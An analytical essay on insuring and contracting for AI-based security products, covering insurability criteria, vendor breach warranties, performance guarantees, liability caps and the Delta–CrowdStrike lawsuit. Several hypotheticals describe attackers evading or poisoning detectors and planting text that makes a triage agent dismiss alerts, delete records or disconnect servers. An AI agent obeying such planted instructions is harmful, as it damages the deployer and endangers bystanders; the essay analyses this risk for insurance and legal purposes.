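Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The right column of the table applies them to attacks on AI security systems.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Attackers choose their victims and their timing |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | A flaw in a shared model could affect many customers |
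| Average loss | A typical cost it can estimate | Costs range from a locked account to a stopped factory |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Few records show whether an attacker fooled a model |
| Information asymmetry | Nearly the same knowledge as the customer | An agent's permissions are hard to see from outside |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers its costs and that customers will pay | Allowing for uncertainty may make cover too expensive |
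| Acceptable coverage limits | Limits that are useful to customers and safe for itself | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Paying ransoms may encourage attackers |
| Legal permissibility | Clear and lawful cover | Liability rules for AI are still changing |

The Geneva Association applied the criteria to generative AI and rated three problems as violations of insurability under traditional insurance models: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry. It describes its ratings as subjective and open to interpretation. CSIS agrees on the three problems in its detailed analysis, although its summary of main findings lists loss frequency instead of average loss. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental problem, because the others become easier to solve once an insurer can verify how a customer uses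 AI.

It considers traditional AI, such as systems that classify data, more insurable than generative AI because its tasks are narrower and its errors more predictable. By that reasoning, a malware classifier should be easier to insure than a triage agent. This probably holds for accidental errors but much less for attacks, as the bypass of Cylance's malware detector showed.

Abraham and Sharkey reply to this pessimism by pointing to cyber insurance, which started small and grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also recommend analysing AI losses in separate categories instead of as a single risk, which is a good answer to part of CSIS's argument. As evidence that AI losses have no stable average, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer pricing cover for an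 email filter needs the cost of payment fraud, for which claims already exist, rather than either of those figures.

Policy limits also make the maximum loss less of an obstacle than the criteria suggest, because they cap what the insurer pays however much the customer loses. CSIS reports that specialist insurers already sell AI cover with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. However, one attack could still cause claims on thousands of policies at once, which a later section considers.

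Even after separating the categories, insurers still struggle to estimate how often losses will occur. CSIS cites a survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market. The survey's organisers noted that most answers reflected opinions rather than data because insurers collected little information on how customers used AI. CSIS also cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers who designed a system for reimbursing users when AI agents fail think the main bottleneck is developing accurate pricing models.

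AIUC benefits from a growing market, but it accepts part of the pessimists' case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC produced with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations (Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*), finds that insurability is getting worse because agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability. It still describes limits in the billions of dollars as achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data, standards and monitoring.

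Zhu warns that insurers will lose the evidence they need if they record early AI losses under general headings such as cyber. They are especially likely to do this with security products. When a phishing email gets past an AI filter and an employee pays a false invoice, the insurer may record a social-engineering fraud without asking why the filter accepted the email. Adding that question to the claim form would start to produce the missing data on frequency.

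### Whether insurers improve security

Insurers have a financial reason to prevent the losses they cover. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. This is most likely when customers already have too little reason to take care, for example because they underestimate rare disasters or could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Trout completed the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

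An insurer may also have reason to pay for protection that no single customer would buy. In Trout's example, a fire-resistant house protects its neighbours too, so the insurer of a whole street gains more from it than the owner does. Testing a security product similarly benefits all its users. Halving the evasion rate saves the invented firm's insurer $19,000 a year in claims. An insurer covering 100 such firms that all use the same filter would save $1.9 million a year, enough to pay a team to attack the filter and report weaknesses to the vendor. But if other insurers cover most of the filter's users, they would get most of the benefit.

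According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to regulate their customers' security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced, and their payments for ransoms arguably helped finance ransomware. The Dutch correlation between insurance and larger ransoms is consistent with that last criticism.

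Trout accepts that insurance can have harmful effects. After some cyber incidents, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That protects against lawsuits but leaves the weakness in place. The deployer of an AI security system might never learn how an attacker fooled its detector.

But Trout also argues that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and they agree on certain controls to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. CSIS, by contrast, writes that cyber insurers never acquired tools for seeing inside their customers' security. Both accounts could be partly right. An outside scan can find an unpatched server, but it is unlikely to reveal that an AI agent has permission to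 delete records, or that a planted sentence can make the agent dismiss an alert. To check those things, an insurer needs the customer's permission records and regular test attacks on the agent.

Trout's argument is also weaker for AI security systems than for its main subject, the developers of the most advanced AI models. Trout finds that insurers can do much less to reduce harm from small risks and from products that injure their own customers. A deployer suffers directly when its filter fails, so it already has a reason to choose a good one, provided it can tell which filters are good. Trout also expects adaptive attackers, who made cyber insurance difficult, to play a smaller part in AI risk in general, but security products face such attackers every day.

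Insurers' past successes are an imperfect guide for the same reason. US workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and Trout partly credits insurers' inspectors. Better technology also contributed, and workplace machines don't adapt to safety guards as attackers adapt to defenses. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved much more accurate than a government report's estimate of one in 20,000 years. They had little data, but they also didn't have to predict the behavior of an adaptive opponent.

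Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable overall, which shows that insurers can price the risk well enough on average. This profit does not show that customers became safer, because higher premiums and narrower cover also raise profits. A better test would compare customers of insurers that began requiring a particular control on different dates. If losses fell more among customers who had to adopt the control than among similar customers whose insurers did not yet require it, the requirement probably helped. The same method could be used to test whether regular adversarial testing of AI security systems reduces claims, and how long the effect lasts after each test.

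## Vendor warranties and insured performance guarantees

A vendor usually knows how well its security product works long before an insurer has claims data on it, and some vendors offer warranties or guarantees based on that knowledge. In a breach warranty, the vendor promises to pay part of a customer's costs if an attack gets past the product. In an insured performance guarantee, the vendor promises a measured result, such as a low number of false alarms, and an insurer bears the cost if the product falls short.

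### What a breach warranty pays

Breach warranties are most common for endpoint protection, which guards laptops, servers and other devices. The table compares SentinelOne's warranty with Sophos' *MDR Complete Warranty* and CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty*. All three vendors use machine learning to detect attacks. Sophos and CrowdStrike attach their warranties to managed services run by their own staff.

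| | SentinelOne | Sophos | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Windows | Windows and macOS | Windows, macOS and Linux |
| Event | Ransomware that encrypts a large portion of files | Ransomware that causes irretrievable loss of data | Ransomware |
| Some required measures | Nearly all detection engines on, all security patches installed | A health score of 100, critical patches within 7 days | Recommended settings at all times, multi-factor login |
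| Costs covered | Actual damages | Legal, notification and publicity costs, fines, up to $100,000 of ransom | Ransomware-related expenses |
| Cap per affected device | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Overall cap | $1 million a year | $1 million a year | $1 million, or $2 million with identity protection |

Suppose ransomware encrypts 300 computers at the factory from the first section and causes the $12 million loss. SentinelOne or Sophos would pay at most $300,000 (2.5% of the loss), and CrowdStrike at most $600,000 (5%). Sophos also excludes business interruption, which is probably the largest part of the factory's loss.

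The customer does not have to prove why the product missed the ransomware, so it could be paid if the attacker evaded or poisoned the detector. It would not be paid for the fraudulent wire transfer or the deleted customer records described in the section on insurance policies, because neither involved ransomware.

Conditions remove much of the remaining cover. Sophos requires customers to back up their data, but pays nothing if the backup can restore most of it. A customer that follows this rule will have a claim mainly when the attackers also destroy the backups. Sophos also refuses claims if the ransomware entered through an unprotected computer on the customer's network, if the attack seems to be state-sponsored, or if a systemic software failure affected customers on a large scale. Sophos could try to apply the last exclusion to an evasion method that worked against many customers.

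SentinelOne's definition of ransomware leaves out malware that a third party introduces "through a breach in the system's security". Read literally, that could exclude most ransomware attacks. SentinelOne probably did not intend this, but the wording gives it grounds to dispute a claim.

Customers also have to act quickly. SentinelOne customers who don't subscribe to its response service must block the ransomware within an hour of discovering it and notify the company within 24 hours. A Sophos customer has 24 hours to report a suspected breach, five days from the incident to notify Sophos of a claim and 15 days to submit the details. Sophos must approve the costs in advance. Its payment is the customer's only remedy for the incident, so the warranty may reduce what the customer could otherwise claim under the main contract.

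When CrowdStrike launched its warranty in 2018, its chief executive, George Kurtz, promised "no hidden caveats and no unachievable requirements" (CrowdStrike's announcement). CrowdStrike's later terms (CrowdStrike, 2021) excluded intruders who came from an unprotected part of the network, and data accessed or deleted through a legitimate application with authorised credentials. Under the same terms, CrowdStrike owed the customer nothing if its own insurer refused to cover a claim.

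### Whether a warranty signals quality

Even a warranty that pays little could help customers choose a security product, because they find it hard to judge products themselves. A poor one seems to work until someone attacks. Woods (2019), in *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, cites incident rates below 0.3% a year in most industries. Woods calculates that, at that rate, a trial of a product that halved the number of attacks would need more than 8,600 organisations to demonstrate any effect, and about 31,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

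The economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers cannot judge quality, cheap and poor products can drive out good ones. He called this a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car. Warranties can prevent this because honouring them costs more for vendors whose products fail more often.

Suppose 1% of a good vendor's customers and 5% of a poor vendor's customers suffer a breach each year, and a warranty pays $200,000 per breach. The warranty costs the good vendor an average of $2,000 per customer each year and the poor vendor $10,000. If customers will pay $5,000 more a year for a product with a warranty, only the good vendor gains by offering one, so buyers can infer from the warranty which product is better.

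Now suppose exclusions rule out 19 claims in 20. The cost per customer falls to $100 for the good vendor and $500 for the poor one. Both can profitably offer the warranty, so buyers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Insurance can weaken the signal in a similar way. If an insurer charges both vendors the same premium to take over their warranty payments, the vendor with the worse product no longer pays for its failures. The warranty still signals quality only if the insurer can tell the products apart and charges more to cover the worse one. Bitdefender, another security vendor, offers a warranty that a separate company, Cysurance, provides. Bitdefender accepts no liability under it, so buyers learn little about the product's quality from the warranty unless Cysurance charges vendors by quality.

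*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) tested the theory with 13,600 customer ratings of 31 endpoint products. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others averaged 4.46. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated each rating as an independent observation even though only five products had warranties, so a few popular vendors could account for the result. Woods acknowledges that ratings reflect factors such as customer service, and that buyers struggle to judge protection even after installing a product. The study is therefore better evidence that vendors with satisfied customers offer warranties than that their products stop more attacks.

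The contracts give less support to the theory. Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties* (2020), examined 15 warranties on security products. Ten promised only to repair or replace the product. The other five covered some costs of an attack, but not regulatory fines or claims by third parties. Sophos now covers fines. Woods and Moore concluded that warranties transferred little risk but did discourage vendors from exaggerating. For example, one company that reviewed source code covered only attacks through vulnerabilities that were already known, so buyers could infer that its review was unlikely to find unknown ones.

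### What vendors have paid

Kurtz said in 2022 that CrowdStrike had paid no claims in the warranty's first four years, according to Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties*. This could mean that the product worked, the terms were narrow, or customers did not bother to claim. Woods told ReversingLabs in 2023 that some vendors boasted of never having paid a claim, even though many organisations using their products had been breached.

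Coalition reports that 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, 500 large companies would make about 130 claims in four years. Many would involve email fraud and other losses that an endpoint warranty doesn't cover, so the comparison is better evidence of the warranty's narrow coverage than of the product's effectiveness.

Warranties can also disappear before customers need them. By 2024, four of the six warranties that vendors announced before 2020 seemed to be gone, including the first, which WhiteHat Security launched in 2014. Sophos can cancel its warranty at any time with reasonable notice. Coalition, which employs Woods, sells cyber insurance and so benefits when companies distrust warranties, but the vendors' own terms support much of its criticism.

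### Insuring a measured result

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, launched aiSure in 2018 to insure the performance of AI models. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that aiSure had few buyers at first, and that Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021 as demand grew. When a vendor guarantees its product, the vendor and customer agree on a performance measure and a threshold. If the product misses the threshold, the vendor must compensate the customer, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor.

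Munich Re's *aiSure* page describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses from unexpected model errors. Its examples include products that detect fraud and predict which web domains will launch attacks. On the same page, a partner refers to performance failures "that aren't caused by malicious attacks". If the cover excludes failures caused by attacks, that would be a serious gap for a security product.

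In March 2021, Deep Instinct, which sells malware detection based on deep learning, announced a guarantee of few false alarms and a separate ransomware warranty, both backed by Munich Re's aiSure. According to Deep Instinct's *Two Industry-leading Warranties Support a Unique Customer Promise* (2021), Munich Re's specialists spent a week at its research centre examining its data, training process and model updates. That review may be better evidence of the product's quality than the guarantee, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to examine the product closely.

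Public accounts of Deep Instinct's false-positive guarantee differ. SC Media's *Deep Instinct to offer $3 million ransomware warranty* reported a false-positive rate below 1%. In a brochure, Deep Instinct (2021) promised fewer than 0.1% false-positive events per device and a refund of half the annual subscription if the product exceeded that. The contract that Deep Instinct published sets the threshold at 0.1 events per purchased device per quarter, and 0.1 is 100 times 0.1%. Customers can claim only if the product exceeds the threshold in two consecutive quarters.

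The figure in the contract is a count of false alarms, not an error rate. If each device checks 1,000 harmless files a quarter, 0.1 false alarms per device means the product wrongly flags one harmless file in 10,000.

### A threshold example

Suppose a company buys protection for 12,000 devices at $30 each, or $360,000 a year. Its threshold is 12,000 × 0.1 = 1,200 false alarms a quarter. For each false alarm above the threshold, Deep Instinct pays 25% of the annual fee for one device, which is $7.50. The total cannot exceed 150% of the annual fees, or $540,000. (The clause could also be read as 25% of the fees for all devices, which would reach the cap after six excess alarms, but that seems unlikely.)

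If an analyst earning $80 an hour spends half an hour on each false alarm, each one costs the company $40.

| False alarms in the first quarter | False alarms in the second quarter | Cost to the company | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,200 | $96,000 | $0 |
| 5,000 | 1,200 | $248,000 | $0 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | $120,000 | $4,500 |

The company receives nothing for the most expensive half-year because the second quarter did not exceed the threshold. Even in the third case, the payment covers less than 4% of the cost. The contract also excludes false alarms on files it defines as "Benign", which seem to include approved business software. A false alarm on such software could disrupt more work than one on an obscure file.

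The guarantee sets no limit on missed attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would meet it. Deep Instinct partly addresses this by requiring customers to use at least moderate security settings and offering the ransomware warranty alongside the guarantee. Under Deep Instinct's published terms, that warranty pays at most $1,000 to $1,500 per infected device and $3 million a year. It excludes the ransom and business interruption, although SC Media had reported that it would cover interruption.

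### Why attackers are harder to guarantee against

Average accuracy is predictable when the test files resemble the files the product will meet in use. Suppose a detector makes 50 errors on 10,000 randomly chosen files. Its true error rate is then probably between 0.4% and 0.7%, and an insurer can back a promise of 1% with little risk. If file *x* turns up with probability *p*(*x*), and *e*(*x*) is 1 when the detector gets it wrong and 0 when it does not, the average error rate is

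Σ *p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*).

An attacker instead searches for a file with *e*(*x*) = 1 and sends it to as many victims as possible. A detector that is right 99.5% of the time on the agreed data can still be wrong every time on that file. More test data of the same kind would make the average more precise but would not make the attacker's search harder.

Vendors can avoid this problem by limiting what they promise. Deep Instinct's false-alarm guarantee excludes events arising from cyber incidents, a term it defines to include malicious acts and malware. If an attacker set off thousands of false alarms to get the customer to switch the product off, Deep Instinct could refuse to pay.

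NetApp, a data storage company, offers a guarantee on its AI ransomware detector that covers only attacks that encrypt whole files and come from known ransomware families NetApp has tested. If the detector misses such an attack, the customer gets up to 80 hours of recovery help, and NetApp tries to update the detector to catch the same attack next time. NetApp pays no money and does not promise that the customer will recover its data.

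Fraud detection is a partial exception, because Munich Re backs products that face fraudsters every day. Fraud losses are often frequent and small, so an insurer can notice a rising loss rate within weeks and change its terms. With ransomware, the first sign that attackers have adapted may be a loss of several million dollars.

A vendor could instead guarantee the result of an adaptive test. It might promise that skilled testers, with 200 attempts per scenario, would breach its agent in no more than 5 of 100 scenarios each quarter. If the true breach rate were 5%, the result would exceed the limit by chance about 38% of the time. To keep that risk below 5%, the vendor would have to raise the limit to 9 scenarios. The vendor would have an incentive to keep up with the testers' methods, but criminals might find other ways to attack.

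### When the threshold is met and the customer still loses

Suppose a vendor guarantees that its detector will block 99% of malicious files, and the factory receives 2,000 of them in a year. The guarantee allows 20 misses. The detector misses only five, so the vendor owes nothing, even though one of the five is ransomware that costs the factory $12 million.

The factory can also receive compensation without suffering a serious loss, if the detector misses 30 files and the factory's other defences stop them all. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this mismatch between a measured trigger and the actual loss. It is small when every error causes about the same loss, as with false alarms that each take an analyst half an hour, but large when one error in a thousand causes nearly all the damage, as with missed intrusions.

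Moving the trigger closer to the loss reduces the mismatch but makes the promise more expensive. A breach warranty, for example, pays after a single successful ransomware attack, whatever the detector's average accuracy. The vendor then bears the risk of an adaptive attacker and limits that risk with the exclusions and per-device caps, which would leave the factory to cover at least 95% of its loss.

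## Contract terms that divide the loss

The main contract determines whether the vendor owes any of the loss that a breach warranty leaves uncovered. To claim under that contract, the deployer has to show that the vendor broke a promise and that the contract does not exclude that kind of loss. If the deployer shows both, the liability cap limits how much the vendor owes.

### A security vendor's standard terms

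CrowdStrike promises in its standard terms that its products will work substantially as their documentation describes. If a product does not, the company will correct the fault, provide a workaround, or end the licence and refund the unused fees. But customers accept that CrowdStrike "does not guarantee or warrant" that it will find every threat, and agree not to hold it responsible for the ones it misses. CrowdStrike may therefore not have breached its terms when an attacker evades one of its detectors.

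The terms also exclude whole categories of loss, including lost profits, lost revenue, lost data and consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a failure). The table applies these terms to losses from earlier sections, as if each vendor had used them.

| Loss | Main obstacles to a claim |
|---|---|
| An employee wires $800,000 after an email evades the filter | No promise to find every threat |
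| Ransomware that a triage agent missed stops the factory | No promise to find every threat, and no liability for lost revenue |
| A hijacked agent deletes a million customer records | No liability for lost data |

An indemnity from the vendor might help a deployer sued by the people whose records disappeared, but CrowdStrike's covers only claims that its products infringe intellectual property rights. It does not cover claims arising from evasion, poisoning or prompt injection.

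The same terms also make customers responsible for everything done under their user accounts, so if a hijacked agent worked through such an account, the vendor could argue that its actions were the customer's own. BT, which runs a managed service using CrowdStrike's product, has customers sign a list of the devices on which it may act automatically, and disclaims responsibility for the effect on devices. A factory that put a production server on that list would probably bear the loss if an attacker tricked the service into isolating the server.

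### A $3.2 million loss and a $150,000 cap

Suppose the invented firm pays $150,000 a year for its email filter, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. An email evades the filter and leads to a loss of $3.2 million, made up of $200,000 in stolen money and $3 million in customers' claims against the firm. The firm has the first policy priced earlier, which has a $100,000 retention and a limit of $1 million above that.

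| Outcome | Firm bears | Insurer bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor owes nothing | $2.2 million | $1 million | $0 |
| The vendor pays the cap to the firm | $2.05 million | $1 million | $150,000 |
| The vendor pays the cap to the insurer | $2.2 million | $850,000 | $150,000 |
| The cap is five years' fees, paid to the firm | $1.45 million | $1 million | $750,000 |

Even if the vendor pays the full cap, it bears less than 5% of the loss. It could owe less than the cap if a court treated the $3 million in customer claims as consequential damages and the firm could prove only part of the theft.

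How a contract defines the fees can matter as much as the number of years. CrowdStrike's cap equals the fees for the whole subscription term, but only for the product at issue. For a three-year subscription at $150,000 a year, the cap would be $450,000. If that price covered a bundle and the filter accounted for $30,000 of it each year, the cap would be $90,000.

Some contracts set a higher liability cap for data breaches. The higher cap often applies only if the vendor fails to protect data it holds, so it might not cover a thief who gets past the filter and steals records from the firm's own network. The firm would have a better argument if a vendor's hosted agent sent the firm's confidential logs to an attacker. CrowdStrike's standard terms contain no higher cap for either case.

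Vendors have a good reason to insist on caps. The invented firm expects losses of $100,000 a year, so a vendor that covered them all would spend two-thirds of its fee doing so. Under a one-year cap shared by all claims, it would pay at most about $27,000 a year on average. Without the cap, the vendor would have to charge much more or turn away customers with a lot to lose.

The cap also reduces the vendor's incentive to improve the filter. Halving the evasion rate would save a total of $50,000 a year. A fully liable vendor would save all of that, but with the cap it would save only about $13,000, and the firm and its insurer would save the rest. The vendor would still have commercial reasons to improve the filter.

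### Duties to patch, test and report

A customer can lose a claim by neglecting its own duties. For example, CrowdStrike's warranties do not cover faults caused by the customer's failure to use an update. This is reasonable for a machine-learning detector, since an update may enable it to recognise a new evasion method. But a customer that delays updates to check them takes on some risk in the meantime.

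Testing whether a security product withstands attacks can breach the vendor's contract. CrowdStrike's terms prohibit running "stress tests", circumventing a product's functions and publishing performance data, although customers may compare products for their own use. An insurer that requires regular adversarial testing could therefore be asking for something the vendor forbids. The deployer should get the vendor's written permission before agreeing to the insurer's condition.

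CrowdStrike's main terms give customers no right to audit the company. They require each side to report unauthorised disclosure of the other's confidential information, including data the product collects from the customer's devices, within 72 hours of learning about the disclosure. But they don't require CrowdStrike to tell customers that attackers have found a way around a detector. A deployer that wants such a warning, perhaps so that people can temporarily check the detector's verdicts, needs to negotiate a separate duty to give notice.

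### Whose fault let the attack through

Even a generous contract is of little use if the deployer can't prove what went wrong. Woods points out that companies run many security controls at once, so it is hard to prove that one product's failure caused a loss. In the factory case, the triage agent dismissed the alert because of planted text. The vendor could blame the model for following the text, the factory for leaving a server unpatched, or the analysts for not checking closed alerts, and each explanation could be partly true.

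The vendor often holds the best evidence. If it hosts the agent, it may have the only record of what the agent read and which version of the model was running. A contract can require the vendor to keep these records for a fixed period and give them to the customer after an incident. The records should also allow the parties to replay the attack, because a language model may respond differently the next time it reads the same text.

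The parties could instead agree on a payment that doesn't depend on fault. For example, the vendor might owe a fixed sum whenever an outsider's instructions caused the agent to delete data. The deployer would still have to prove that the instructions caused the deletion, but not that the vendor had been careless. The vendor would probably demand limits on the agent's permissions in return.

### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

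The best-known recent attempt to get around a security vendor's liability cap is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike, which arose from an accident rather than an attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability below $10 million. If that limit holds, Delta can recover at most 2% of its claimed loss, however badly CrowdStrike behaved.

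Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Besides breach of contract, it alleged gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and a defective product. These claims matter because courts in many US states will not let a contract excuse gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, even if it validly limits liability for ordinary mistakes.

Delta also had to overcome the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a company from using a negligence claim to recover purely financial losses that a contract addresses. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's account that the gross negligence claim survived because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, which could create duties beyond the contract.

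In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike to proceed. On gross negligence, she noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error (ITPro, *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*). In the trespass claim, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates and so entered Delta's systems without permission. CrowdStrike replies that the contract authorised it to update those systems, according to ch-aviation.

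News reports disagree about which other claims the judge dismissed. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices, and says the ruling suggests that the cap would still limit any damages. It adds that Georgia courts may dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it could not succeed. The ruling therefore shows only that Delta has an arguable case for avoiding the cap.

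The case remains undecided. CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in its report for the quarter to April 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence, and no later ruling appears to have been reported by early December. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, warned in Security Management that a customer in Delta's position could win a "nominal victory" and spend more on the lawsuit than it recovers.

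The two companies also dispute who was at fault. CrowdStrike filed its own suit, blaming Delta's negligence for the scale of the cancellations. The US Department of Transportation investigated why Delta took longer than other airlines to recover, and has since closed its investigation.

A claim of gross negligence would be harder to make after an attack. The closest equivalent to the test on a single computer would be running a new version of a detector against well-known evasion methods before releasing it. Skipping this step could expose a vendor to an argument like Delta's. If the detector passed and an attacker then evaded it with a method nobody had seen before, the vendor would have a much better defence and the cap would be more likely to hold.

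A cap normally binds only the parties to the contract. Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued it for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

### When the insurer tries to recover

An insurer that has paid a claim can often pursue the vendor in the policyholder's place, which is called subrogation, but it normally has only the rights the policyholder had. If the invented firm could recover at most $150,000 from its vendor, its insurer can recover no more than that, even though the insurer paid $1 million and never agreed to the cap.

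The firm and its insurer may then compete for the same $150,000, because the firm also has $2.2 million in uninsured losses. Which of them is paid first depends on the policy and the applicable law. A firm with a low limit should check this before it buys the policy.

Some contracts contain a waiver of subrogation, in which the deployer gives up its insurer's right to recover from the vendor. The insurer then bears its full $1 million. If the vendor were liable for every missed email and the insurer had first claim on any money recovered, the insurer could recover about $20,000 a year on average, roughly half of the $38,000 it expects to pay. A waiver would remove that recovery, so the insurer might charge more for the policy. Standard terms like CrowdStrike's already make recovery unlikely, so a waiver may cost the insurer much less. A deployer should still tell its insurer about a waiver,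 because signing one that the policy does not allow could endanger its cover.

United Airlines' losses from the same outage show how much can fall on a customer and its insurers. United puts its covered loss at $113.7 million, of which it had to bear the first $50 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United says that seven insurers paid but Homesite refused to pay its $5 million share. It is suing Homesite, and CrowdStrike is not a defendant in that case. Insurers that tried to recover their payments from CrowdStrike would face whatever limits United had accepted in its contract with CrowdStrike.

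Money from a third party can also reduce an insurance claim, because insurance generally does not pay for the same loss twice. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports the insurer's argument that third parties have already fully compensated United. A deployer that settles with its vendor should record which losses the settlement covers. It should also consult its insurer before settling, because a settlement might waive the insurer's right to recover from the vendor.

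### Model providers and promises without money

A deployer usually has no contract with the model provider, so if the model follows a planted instruction, the deployer has to claim against the security vendor. The vendor then has to seek recovery under its own contract with the model provider. If the vendor owes the deployer $150,000 and that contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees of $20,000, the vendor can recover at most $20,000, even if the model alone caused the loss.

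An indemnity limited to intellectual property, like CrowdStrike's, would not cover the vendor's losses from a prompt injection. The vendor would need an indemnity that expressly covers instructions planted by outsiders. A provider is unlikely to offer that without limits, because the vendor decides what the agent may read and do. If the provider publishes how often attacks succeed, the vendor will also struggle to argue that it expected a model that never obeys planted text.

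A broad indemnity can be worth little if the company that gave it runs out of money. Suppose a small vendor promises to cover all losses from prompt injection but has $2 million to pay claims. If one weakness costs 100 customers $200,000 each, the vendor owes $20 million and can pay each customer only $20,000.

Customers can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to carry insurance. A UK public contract on Contracts Finder that incorporates CrowdStrike's terms requires the supplier to hold professional indemnity insurance of at least £1 million per claim and to keep it for six years after the contract ends. The six years matter because this kind of policy usually covers claims made while it is in force, and a customer may discover a poisoned model long after the contract ends.

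Requiring the vendor to carry insurance does not raise the liability cap, so it only helps the customer collect what the vendor already owes. The customer should also check whether the policy excludes AI and whether all the vendor's customers share one annual limit. In the example with 100 customers, a policy that paid £1 million per claim but no more than £2 million a year would run out after two claims.

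Insurance may work as intended for a large vendor. CrowdStrike reports that it offered settlements to some customers after the 2024 outage, that the amount was not material to its accounts, and that its insurance will cover the full amount.

### Who can negotiate

CrowdStrike's standard terms apply unless a customer has another valid agreement with the company. Some large customers do, such as the State of Ohio, which has a *Master Cloud Services Agreement* (2022). CrowdStrike also reports that it has sometimes agreed to indemnities beyond intellectual property, and that its indemnities and warranties have not cost it a material amount. Exceptions therefore seem possible, but it is unclear how often customers get them. Even a customer as large as Delta had a contract that limited liability and excluded consequential damages.

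A firm that pays $150,000 a year is unlikely to persuade a large vendor to accept unlimited liability. It is more likely to win terms that place little burden on the vendor unless something goes wrong, such as permission to test the product, access to the agent's records after an incident, and prompt warning of a known evasion method. If the vendor also agrees to a higher cap, the firm should ask for it to apply to hijacked agents and missed attacks as well as to breaches of the vendor's own systems. Otherwise it may not cover the losses the firm bought the product to prevent.

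## Who is legally liable when an attacker exploits an AI system

A liability cap normally binds only the companies that agreed to it. Suppose an attacker makes a factory's AI agent disconnect the furnace controls, and a visiting technician suffers burns. The technician has no contract with the security vendor, but can sue it under tort law, the general law on compensation for harm. The attacker is also liable, but victims can seldom find an attacker or collect money from one, so they are more likely to sue the vendor or the deployer, which may have made the attack possible.

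### Negligence when someone else commits the crime

To win a negligence case in the United States, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused a loss that the law compensates as a result. Suppose a vendor has known for six months that attackers can evade its malware detector and has not fixed the flaw. An attacker exploits it to install ransomware, which shuts down a furnace's safety controls, and a technician is burned. In a second case, a deployer has let its triage agent control production servers, although the agent only needs to read logs. An attacker plants text that makes the agent disconnect a server, and a technician is burned as a result.

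Courts do not generally expect companies to protect strangers from criminals. But *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) explains that there is a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. Courts apply this duty more readily to a company whose own actions created the danger. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a hospital group owed a duty of care to 62,000 current and former employees whose data hackers had stolen. The group had collected the data and allegedly stored it on an internet-connected system without adequate security. The deployer is in a similar position, because it chose to give control of a server to an agent that reads text from attackers. The vendor can argue that it created no danger and owed duties only to its customer. The technician would have to argue that the factory relied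 on the detector to keep people safe, which some courts accept as grounds for a duty to third parties.

To judge whether a defendant was careless, American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

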